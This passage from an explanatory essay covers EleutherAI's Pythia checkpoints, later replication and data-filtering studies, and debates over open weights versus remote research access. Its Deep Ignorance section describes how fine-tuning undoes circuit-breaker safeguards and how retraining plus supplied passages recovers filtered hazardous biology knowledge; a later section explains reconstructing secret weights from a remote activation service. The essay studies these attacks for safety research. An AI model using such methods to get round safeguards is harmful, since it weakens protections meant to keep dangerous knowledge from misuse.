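One likely reason for the neglect is that the checkpoints total about 6 terabytes, and each needs the same hardware to run as the finished model. The first checkpoint also comes late, at step 1,000, when GPT-NeoX-20B had already trained on more than 3 billion tokens (3.15 million per step). No smaller model had been trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher who saw a skill appear at step 40,000 could not check whether model size affected the timing.

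### One recipe at eight sizes

Biderman and colleagues wanted a suite of models that was public along with its training data, kept a consistent design across sizes, and let researchers link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had read by then. They found no existing suite that met all three conditions, so they trained their own in eight sizes. The table gives each size's training time in hours on one A100 processor and the finished model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

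| Model | Layers | Width | A100 hours | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 510 | 18.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 1,030 | 32.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 2,540 | 51.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 4,830 | 56.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 7,120 | 61.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 14,240 | 64.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 33,500 | 67.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 72,300 | 70.5% |

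The largest Pythia model falls between GPT-J (68%) and GPT-NeoX-20B (72%). Even within Pythia, width and depth don't always increase together, since the 1B model is wider than the 410M model but has fewer layers.

Each step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and every model trained for 143,000 steps, or

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 \times 143{,}000 \approx 300 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

All the models were trained on the same sequences in the same order. EleutherAI also released a program that reconstructs every batch, so a researcher can look up exactly what a model was trained on at step 50,000. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

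The suite has two versions. One set of eight models trained on less than one full pass of the original Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens. The other set trained for about one and a half passes on a copy with near-duplicates removed, which contains 207 billion tokens. Removing the near-duplicates had no clear effect on performance.

Much of Pythia's design came from the earlier models. It uses the GPT-NeoX library and GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer. Its attention heads and MLPs run in parallel, a setting labeled "gpt-j-residual" in its settings file, and its rule for setting initial weights also comes from GPT-J. Like both earlier models, Pythia uses separate matrices to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. Biderman and colleagues kept them separate because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

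Pythia also took over rotary embeddings, which tell an attention head how far apart two tokens are. The model rotates part of each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_\alpha$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ match to the degree

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k.$$

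The positions appear on the right side only as the distance $n-m$, so a head that attends three tokens back can work the same way anywhere in the text.

The main change in Pythia was the control over training. Biderman and colleagues used the same batch size for every model, although researchers commonly believed that small models needed smaller batches. They also used the parallel layers in every model, although earlier reports had found that these hurt models with fewer than 6 billion weights. They expected the small models to lose some performance, but all sizes did about as well as Meta's OPT models of equal size.

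EleutherAI also trained every model twice. In the first round, three models used larger batches than the rest, and the two largest followed a different schedule for the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights. EleutherAI corrected both, added the early checkpoints and replaced the public models in March 2023, leaving the old ones available under another name. Training two versions of the suite twice took 544,280 A100 hours on computers provided by Stability AI.

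### Changing the pronouns near the end

Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the suite with three case studies. The first examined how much a model's gender bias depends on the pronouns in its training text, which earlier research on GPT-J had not studied.

The Pythia researchers took four models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training each from a checkpoint about 10,000 steps before the end. They used the same text as before, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The altered text made up the last 7% of training, and for the 1.4B model they also tried the last 21%. Since nothing else changed, any difference from the original model had to come from the pronoun change.

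In the WinoBias test, the model reads a sentence with two occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and picks "him" or "her" to refer to one of them. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The intervention lowered the score at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell, most clearly in the larger models, on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences. LAMBADA scores barely changed.

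A model that had learned to answer "her" every time would score close to 0.5 on WinoBias, and so look unbiased, if the test contained equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs. This may explain part of the improvement in the other models, but it can't explain the 6.9B model's reversal.

### Does it matter when a model reads something?

The second study continues the work on memorisation in GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Several of the researchers expected a model to memorise text better if the text came late in training, because the model would have less time to absorb it into its general knowledge. If so, a developer could protect private data by placing it early in training.

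For every training sequence, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then went through the sequences in training order, 512 at a time, and counted how many in each group the finished model had memorised. If memorised sequences turn up at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution,

$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}.$$

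In this distribution the variance equals the mean. A rate that changed during training would make the variance larger than the mean. If groups averaged 2 memorised sequences in the first half of training and 6 in the second, the overall mean would be 4 but the variance would be 8, because the difference between the halves adds to the random variation.

The counts for the 12B model fitted a Poisson distribution very well, with or without duplicates in the data, so the position of a text in training made little difference. Biderman and colleagues conclude that reordering the data won't prevent memorisation. They still suggest putting sensitive text first, so that developers can notice a problem before training ends. The test covered only the first 64 tokens of each sequence and one length of prompt, because trying all reasonable lengths would have taken about as much compute as training the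 models again.

### Common numbers, checkpoint by checkpoint

The third study repeats Razeghi and colleagues' arithmetic test, in which GPT-J was much better at multiplying common numbers than rare ones. Biderman and colleagues tested models of several sizes at points throughout training, and counted how often numbers appeared in only the text each model had been trained on up to that point. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common and least common tenths of numbers when the prompt includes four worked examples.

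| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The final gap in the 12B model is close to the 77.6 points that Razeghi and colleagues measured in GPT-J with two examples. The gap never became large in the two smaller models, mainly because they rarely multiplied correctly.

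Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion weights begin to show a link between frequency and accuracy. Their multiplication figures don't fit that description well, because both large models already had gaps of around 30 points by step 39,000 and the 12B model's gap grew fairly steadily across checkpoints.

The checkpoints show when the gap opens, but not whether the model does better on common numbers because it has seen them more often or because they are easier to multiply. Finding out would require changing the training data, as in the pronoun experiment. Biderman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the general-knowledge questions that Kandpal and colleagues had used, and again mainly the larger models improved as training went on.

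### What a checkpoint can stand for

Researchers were still using Pythia's checkpoints in 2026, when *The Ignition Index* measured how abruptly grammatical information becomes readable from one layer to the next. In Pythia 410M this measure jumped by 67% around step 256, a change that checkpoints starting at step 1,000 would have missed.

After step 1,000, however, Pythia's spacing is no finer than GPT-NeoX-20B's. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, by a researcher who publishes as teys7007, describes a case where this was too coarse. For part of its training, the 160M model does worse than chance at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To find out when, the researcher retrained the model from scratch, saving it every 50 steps, and found that its performance was lowest at step 2,850. Almost no one could retrain GPT-NeoX-20B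 for such a purpose.

A checkpoint also differs from a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints from the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematics. The shorter runs had completed their learning-rate schedules, while the long run was still partway through its own. So Pythia's checkpoint at step 20,000 probably understates what a model designed for 42 billion tokens could do.

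### Training the same model ten times

With only one training run per size, an unusual result might be due to the random numbers that set the initial weights and shuffle the text. Biderman and colleagues knew this but decided against repeated runs because 25 runs of the whole suite would have cost about $10 million.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied some of the missing runs. They trained nine more copies of each of five small models, from 14 to 410 million weights, changing only the random seed, the number that determines both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Together with the original runs this gives ten per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints.

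Accuracy was much the same from run to run. Of the 50 runs, only two 410M models stood out, and in both of them the training loss had suddenly spiked. The individual answers were less stable. To compare two runs, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models choose the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. On four-choice questions with 25% agreement by chance, models that agree 62.5% of the time have a kappa of 0.5. That is roughly where the runs ended up, after a peak of about 0.7 near step 1,000. Two copies can therefore have almost the same score while differing on many of the questions.

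Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests caused this variation, rather than the models, because some of the tests are short or badly made. They used CrowS-Pairs as one of the tests, so the pronoun study's result on it is less certain than a single comparison suggests, although that study did compare two versions of the same run.

The extra runs also help answer an open question about the work on GPT-J's internals, which is whether a component found in one model exists in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. In nine runs at each of four sizes, these heads appeared at about the same time, around step 1,000, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions in the network varied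 much more. If this holds for other heads, a finding that ten heads in GPT-J perform a task might also apply to a retrained GPT-J, but the list of those ten heads would not. The models were small enough for Trott to run all this on a laptop, but their size is also the main weakness of the experiments, since the largest has less than a tenth of GPT-J's weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

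Attempts to delete facts from GPT-J had shown that attackers can still extract the facts from an edited model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B on 550 billion tokens of newer data instead of the Pile.

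The filtering targeted biology that might help someone build a weapon. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, which were about 8% of the main training documents. The strictest version removed them all. For the last phase of training, a milder version also used a small language model to check the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

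O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On another version, which never shows the model the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability.

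They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations for harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

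The filtered models could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, as a model connected to a search engine would. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Training on deliberately false biology, which the researchers had expected to strengthen the protection, worked no better than filtering alone. The questions test factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, and the unfiltered model got only about half of the original set right.

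Like the pronoun study, Deep Ignorance changes part of the training data, keeps the rest as similar as possible and compares the models. Its data differs from Pythia's, so a filtered model should be compared with the unfiltered one that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside it, not with Pythia 6.9B.

### Descendants and look-alikes

PolyPythias reuses Pythia's code, settings and data, and Deep Ignorance reuses its architecture. Biderman is an author of both. Pythia's links to EleutherAI's other successors are harder to establish.

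The American research institute Ai2 also releases checkpoints for its OLMo models, and researchers use them alongside Pythia's. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examines Pythia together with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The OLMo checkpoints cover later stages of training that Pythia doesn't have, including the stage where a model learns to follow instructions, and can reveal sudden changes in those stages. For example, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint in a late training phase that used selected data.

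In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the release includes training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) adds that the models largely share an architecture, vocabulary and training method. This sounds much like Pythia on a far larger scale, but the institute's founder, Eric Xing, gave other reasons for it: to set a standard for openness and to show that open models can compete on performance.

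Resemblance to Pythia alone is weak evidence of its influence, because others had released training checkpoints before it. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues released ten training runs of GPT-2 models with 600 checkpoints each. Pythia added a wide range of model sizes, all trained on data in the same known order.

Such releases are still rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen prominent open models came with the full training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In its 2026 account of its work, EleutherAI still gives Pythia as its example of a model suite and names no successor. Its newer projects include the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, and a programme with the research organisation FAR.AI on building safety into open-weight models during pretraining.

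## How much of the work needed open weights

EleutherAI claimed that people outside the large laboratories could do safety research only if somebody gave them a large model. A study is good evidence for this if it had to do something with GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B that no paid API allowed, and if it could not have used another available model. Most of the research on the two models needed more than an API, but far less of it needed these two models in particular.

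### Twenty-two studies side by side

The table lists only a selection of studies. It omits the later editing methods and the retrained copies of GPT-J, and it is weighted towards studies of model internals.

The access levels are reading text (1), reading probabilities (2), reading activations (3), changing activations or taking gradients (4), changing weights (5), searching the training data (6) and comparing checkpoints (7). The table lists only the access that work on GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B required. The models' role is "main" if one of them supplied the most detailed results. The bearing on safety is "direct" if the study examined a possible harm or a way to detect one, and "indirect" if it explained a mechanism or built a tool. Some of these labels are judgement calls.

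| Study | Main model | Role of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B | Access | Institutions | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, ROME | GPT-2 XL | Supporting | 4, 5 | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | Indirect |
| Meng and colleagues, MEMIT | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | Main | 4, 5 | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | Indirect |
| Hase and colleagues, tracing and editing | GPT-J | Main | 4, 5 | Google, with a student researcher | Indirect |
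| Patil and colleagues, deleted facts | GPT-J | Main | 4, 5 | University of North Carolina | Direct |
| Geva and colleagues, factual recall | GPT-2 XL | Supporting | 4 | Mostly Google | Indirect |
| Hernandez and colleagues, linear relations | GPT-J | Main | 4 | Universities | Indirect |
| Sharma and colleagues, LASER | GPT-J | Main | 5, 6 | Microsoft Research | Indirect |
| Belrose and colleagues, tuned lens | Pythia | Supporting | 3 | Mostly EleutherAI | Direct |
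| Pal and colleagues, Future Lens | GPT-J | Main | 4 | Northeastern, Massachusetts | Indirect |
| Halawi and colleagues, wrong examples | GPT-J | Main | 4 | Berkeley | Direct |
| Burns and colleagues, CCS | Six models | Supporting | 3 | Berkeley, Peking University | Direct |
| Todd and colleagues, function vectors | GPT-J | Main | 4 | Northeastern | Indirect |
| Stolfo and colleagues, arithmetic | GPT-J | Main | 4 | ETH Zürich, Technion | Indirect |
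| Kantamneni and Tegmark, addition | GPT-J | Main | 4 | MIT | Indirect |
| Nikankin and colleagues, heuristics | Llama 3 8B | Supporting | 4 | Mainly universities | Indirect |
| Carlini and colleagues, memorisation | GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Main | 1, 6 | Mostly Google | Direct |
| Nasr and colleagues, extraction | Several | Supporting | 1, 6 | Google DeepMind and others | Direct |
| Razeghi and colleagues, number frequency | GPT-J | Main | 1, 6 | UC Irvine, Microsoft, Allen Institute | Indirect |
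| Kandpal and colleagues, rare facts | Several | Supporting | 1, 6 | University of North Carolina, Google | Indirect |
| Lin and colleagues, TruthfulQA | GPT-3 | Supporting | 1, 2 | Oxford, OpenAI | Direct |
| Rumbelow and Watkins, strange tokens | GPT-2, GPT-J | Supporting | 3 | SERI-MATS | Direct |
| Jones and colleagues, automated audits | Several | Supporting | 4 | Mostly Berkeley | Direct |

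(Rumbelow and Watkins read token vectors, which are weights. Reading weights has no level of its own, so they count under level 3.)

Seventeen of the 22 studies required reading or changing activations or weights, which OpenAI's customers could not do. The other five needed only text or probabilities from the model itself, but four of them also needed its training data.

Twelve studies relied mainly on GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B. Ten of them needed the model's internals, and these are the best evidence for EleutherAI's claim. Only two of the ten bear directly on safety, the attempt to delete facts from GPT-J and the work on wrong examples in the prompt. Only MEMIT used GPT-NeoX-20B as a main model, alongside GPT-J, and none of the studies used that model's checkpoints.

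Author affiliations support EleutherAI's case more clearly. All fourteen studies with no author at a large technology company or AI laboratory needed access to model internals. The five studies that did not need it each had at least one such author. Part of this pattern comes from how the studies were selected, but it is what one would expect if outsiders used open models mainly for things they could not buy.

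Bucknall and Trager (2023) made a broader count in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. In April 2023 they collected 66 AI safety papers and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

| Researchers | Their own organisation's model | API | Open model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
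| Companies and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the university papers used only open models. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied an in-house model, nine studied an open one, two used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone. The sample began with publications from five AI companies and research groups and expanded to papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how much of the field used in-house models.

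### The seven works EleutherAI cited

In the GPT-NeoX-20B report, Black and colleagues wrote that the benefits of release were "not hypothetical". They cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier releases had "explicitly enabled". Not all of the seven fit that description:

- Zhang and colleagues studied counterfactual memorisation in 2021. They took a model's average accuracy on a text when the text was in its training data and subtracted the average accuracy when it was not. If the two figures are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. A finished model can't supply both figures, so they trained many models of their own. This does not support the claim.
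- Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel argued in 2022 that removing duplicates from training data reduces privacy risks. The comparison needs similar models trained with and without duplicates, and GPT-J has no deduplicated twin. Black and colleagues themselves complain that papers reporting gains from deduplication had not released the models that showed them. The support is doubtful.
- Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models, and could not have done so without the Pile. This supports the claim that open models enable research. But the same six people wrote this paper and the one on counterfactual memorisation, and most of them worked at Google.
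- Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a public collection of images with captions, in 2021. Their paper is a case for publishing datasets. It is not about a language model, and elsewhere in their report Black and colleagues list it as criticism of a dataset.
- nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on GPT-2. This supports the claim, although the model came from OpenAI.
- Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing and ROME mainly on GPT-2 XL, so here too OpenAI's release mattered most.
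- Lin and colleagues used GPT-J and its smaller relatives as a second case for TruthfulQA, but built the test around GPT-3, which they reached through an API. The support is partial.

Three of the seven clearly depended on an open language model, and two of those mainly used GPT-2. The claim covers "previous models" from any developer, so GPT-2 is a fair example of what open release makes possible, but it is weaker evidence for releasing a model more than ten times the size of GPT-2 XL.

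Black and colleagues cite Razeghi and colleagues' work on number frequency in their discussion of arithmetic but leave it off this list, although it used both GPT-J and the Pile and would have been a better example. EleutherAI later chose its examples more carefully. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Biderman said that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models to study how and why language models behave as they do. She linked to four studies, including ROME, Carlini and colleagues' memorisation paper and Razeghi and colleagues' paper, all three of which used GPT-J.

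In the same statement, Biderman said that with open models it is "very easy" to find out whether a system is reliable and can be controlled. The work on GPT-J suggests otherwise, since researchers with complete access to the model still disagree about how it adds two numbers and found no reliable way to delete a fact from it. Biderman was also a senior adviser on the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues on whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

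### What researchers could have used instead

GPT-2 XL would have been enough for a good part of the work. Causal tracing, ROME and much of Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall came from experiments on it, and Rumbelow and Watkins could have found their strange tokens in GPT-2 alone.

Arithmetic is the clearest exception, because researchers can trace a calculation only if the model can perform it. That ability doesn't depend on size alone. On two-digit subtraction, Black and colleagues measured 21.6% accuracy for GPT-J and 68.0% for GPT-NeoX-20B, but only 7.6% for the GPT-3 model of about GPT-J's size. The largest GPT-3 model, with nearly nine times as many weights as GPT-NeoX-20B, got 58.0%. Black and colleagues suspect that the mathematics in the Pile made the difference. If so, another open model of GPT-J's size might have been too poor at arithmetic for this research.

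For most other topics, researchers had few alternatives at first and several soon afterwards. When Black and colleagues listed the open GPT-style models larger than GPT-2 in the spring of 2022, they found very few from outside their own group. Megatron-11B came with code that did not work, PanGu-α was a Chinese-language model, and Meta's FairSeq models, with up to 13 billion weights, had appeared only in December 2021. So for about half a year, there was no real alternative to GPT-J among English models of its kind that anyone could download and run.

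By the summer of 2022 OPT and BLOOM were available, and Meta's first Llama models followed in February 2023. Fifteen of the 22 studies date from 2023 or later. In principle their authors could have used one of these models, but some would have paid a price:

- The logit lens gives poor readings on BLOOM and on a small version of OPT, at least without the corrections that the tuned lens adds.
- Meta did not publish OPT's training text, so nobody could have matched its answers with what it had read. BLOOM was better in this respect, and Kandpal and colleagues were able to count relevant documents for it.
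- ROME and MEMIT had made GPT-J a common point of comparison. A later editing method tested only on OPT would have been harder to judge against them.

Without GPT-J, much of this research would probably have started some months later and on less convenient models. That estimate assumes Meta and BLOOM's developers would have released their models anyway, and it applies less well to some studies. The work on number frequency, for example, appeared in February 2022 and needed both a model that could multiply and the data it was trained on. No other release offered both.

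The laboratories might have been able to do the research themselves, since they have the staff and better models. In 2026, for example, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published work on the internal patterns that a model could put into words. According to Pierucci and colleagues, they named these patterns the "J-space" and described them as a form of global workspace. Outsiders can try the method on open models.

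Outsiders can't check a finding about a closed model's internals unless its owner lets them. Such checks were a large part of the work on GPT-J. Hase and colleagues used the same model and dataset as Meng and colleagues to show that tracing did not predict where edits would work. A company might have found this out about its own method, but it would have had less reason to look and no obligation to publish. Suresh and Hariharan, two independent researchers, could continue AlphaEdit's tests well past where the original study stopped because both the model and the code were public.

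### Looking inside without a copy

An owner can also keep the weights and run experiments for other people. Under structured access, researchers get only the access their project requires, usually through an API with extra functions. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers about what such a service should offer. Seven of them, all at universities, said a lack of access often determined whether they pursued a project.

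Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" with stable versions of each model, output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and information about the training data. This would improve on an ordinary API, but it would not have replaced open weights for the research on GPT-J, because the core list leaves out reading and changing activations. Of the 22 studies, only TruthfulQA could clearly have run on this API. They recognise that interpretability needs more, and expect access to internals to become important if the methods mature.

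Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a service that does give access to activations. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a research computing service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open models loaded on its machines. Several of the people behind it, including Todd, Pal, Sen Sharma and Bau, had worked on the studies of GPT-J. An experiment runs as follows:

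1. The researcher writes a short program with NNsight, an extension of the common machine-learning library PyTorch. The program states which internal values to read and which to replace.
2. NNsight turns the program into a graph of operations. "Getters" take values out of the model's computation, and "setters" put new ones in. A setter can't alter a value that its own getter depends on, since that would make the computation circular.
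3. The server checks that the graph contains only permitted operations and carries them out while the model runs.
4. The researcher gets back only the values that the program marked for saving.

In one example, the program sets three neurons in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then predicts "lie".

NDIF does not let users touch the weights, because several people share one copy of the model. But a change in activations can imitate a change in weights. ROME's edit replaces the matrix $W$ with $W' = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. For any key $k$, the edited layer returns

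$$W'k = Wk + \Lambda\,\big((C^{-1}k_*)^T k\big).$$

A setter can add the last term to the layer's normal output, and the model then behaves exactly as if its weights had been edited. In the small example used for ROME, $W$ and $C$ are identity matrices, $k_* = (1,1)$ and $\Lambda = (1,0)$. For the key $(1,0)$, the extra term is $(1,0)$ and the output is $(2,0)$, the same as after the real edit. Calculating $\Lambda$ and $C$ requires only activations and gradients, so a researcher could reproduce ROME without seeing $W$. The same method works for MEMIT. LASER is harder to reproduce because it requires decomposing the weight matrix itself.

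Remote access could therefore have served nearly all of the 17 studies that needed internals, had anyone offered it. But NDIF appeared three years after GPT-J, and it hosts models whose weights are already open. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call its lack of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They think companies could technically offer the same service while keeping their weights secret, and point out that Anthropic's researchers already inspect large models remotely through an internal system called Garçon.

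Keeping the weights secret may be harder than that suggests. If a service returns the inputs and outputs of one of GPT-J's MLP matrices, and each input has 16,384 coordinates, a user who collects slightly more than 16,384 independent pairs can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. To prevent this, a company would have to limit what its servers return, for example to a final score. NDIF can calculate scores on the server, which is enough for activation patching but not for a researcher who wants to look through the activations for something unexpected.

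The owner of a remote service also decides who may use it and for what, whereas nobody can withdraw a copy of GPT-J that a researcher has already downloaded. Biderman told the Senate forum that companies censor research on the limits of their models and regularly suspend the accounts of people who do it. The news report she links to is about Google's control over research by its own staff.

It remains unsettled how much access outsiders should have to the strongest models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between what employees of the leading laboratories can use and what outside safety researchers can use. It argues for closing the gap mainly so that outsiders can use strong models to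 work on safety problems. Ordinary use of the models may be enough for that purpose.

### Cost as a second barrier

Open weights are of little use to researchers who can't run the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. They rated the models by their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40%, such as GPT-J.

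By then, much stronger open models existed, so a lack of access to weights can't explain the figure. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. The hardware requirements make this plausible. GPT-J fits easily on the single 48 GB card that many of the studies used. The largest of the first Llama models, with 65 billion weights, takes up 130 GB and needs three such cards for the weights alone. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a model with 530 billion weights needs a terabyte of memory, spread over several machines.

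Cost explains only part of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose GPT-J over Llama 3.1 8B, a far better model that needs only slightly more memory, because GPT-J's neurons are easier to analyse. Sharma and colleagues wanted public training data. Others needed results they could compare with earlier ones. Work published in the spring of 2023 may also have begun before the first Llama models came out. The 60.6% figure includes all of these cases. It is also somewhat rough, because some of the models had no recorded MMLU score and the researchers used the scores of similar models instead.

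Weak models limit what researchers can find out, even when they are cheap and fully open. A researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted to study how a model keeps track of variables, for example when a user says that "x" stands for a certain word. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but "GPT-Neo 20B", presumably GPT-NeoX-20B, struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining the mechanism of a model that couldn't do the task. The work on truth had run into the same problem with GPT-J.

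EleutherAI never claimed that open weights were enough, and Biderman asked the Senate forum for public money to give researchers more computing power. She said that no American university had trained a language model with at least 20 billion parameters, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

### Did the releases speed up AI development?

If open weights help safety researchers, they also help people who want to build stronger systems. Anyone who thinks safety research needs more time has reason to object to a release that shortens that time, even if the release leads to many good papers.

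Black and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would do little to accelerate capabilities research. The organisations pushing hardest for new capabilities already had more powerful models and would gain nothing from this one. And, as Leahy had already argued, GPT-3 had made public the decisive fact that scaling works. The release would help people with little money and few computers, and Black and colleagues thought safety and ethics researchers were more likely to be in that position than capabilities researchers.

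The argument about the leading organisations is convincing with regard to their models. The largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 40.9% of the trivia questions that Black and colleagues tried, compared with 25.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B, and OpenAI had no use for a weaker model. But groups behind the leaders also affect the pace of AI development by adding competition, and a free model, a training library and a large cleaned dataset all save them work. AI21 Labs, for example, used EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, for Jurassic-1, though this shows a company benefiting from open data rather than open weights.

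EleutherAI has also described the effect of openness differently to different audiences. In the GPT-NeoX-20B report, it said its contribution to capabilities was likely to be limited. Biderman told the Senate forum that open research was the core engine of innovation in AI and that researchers who published their work had created the key components of every large language model. Both statements can be true if methods speed up progress and finished models mostly don't. But EleutherAI published methods too, and its critics could quote the Senate statement to support their case.

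Some of this research also produced ways to improve models. Sharma and colleagues' LASER, which came out of work on how GPT-J stores facts, makes a model more accurate. Kandpal and colleagues studied a weakness and found that adding search results to the prompt reduces it. No one has measured how much research of this kind, or the release of the models themselves, advanced the field, so claims that the acceleration was negligible and claims that it was serious both rest on judgement.

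Black and colleagues wrote that their reasoning "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and that anyone with a powerful model should think carefully about what to release, how and when. Leahy's decisions had also varied with the circumstances. In 2019, before EleutherAI existed, he made his own version of GPT-2 but withheld it after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. Two years later he argued for releasing much larger models, saying that GPT-3 had already shown such models could be built.
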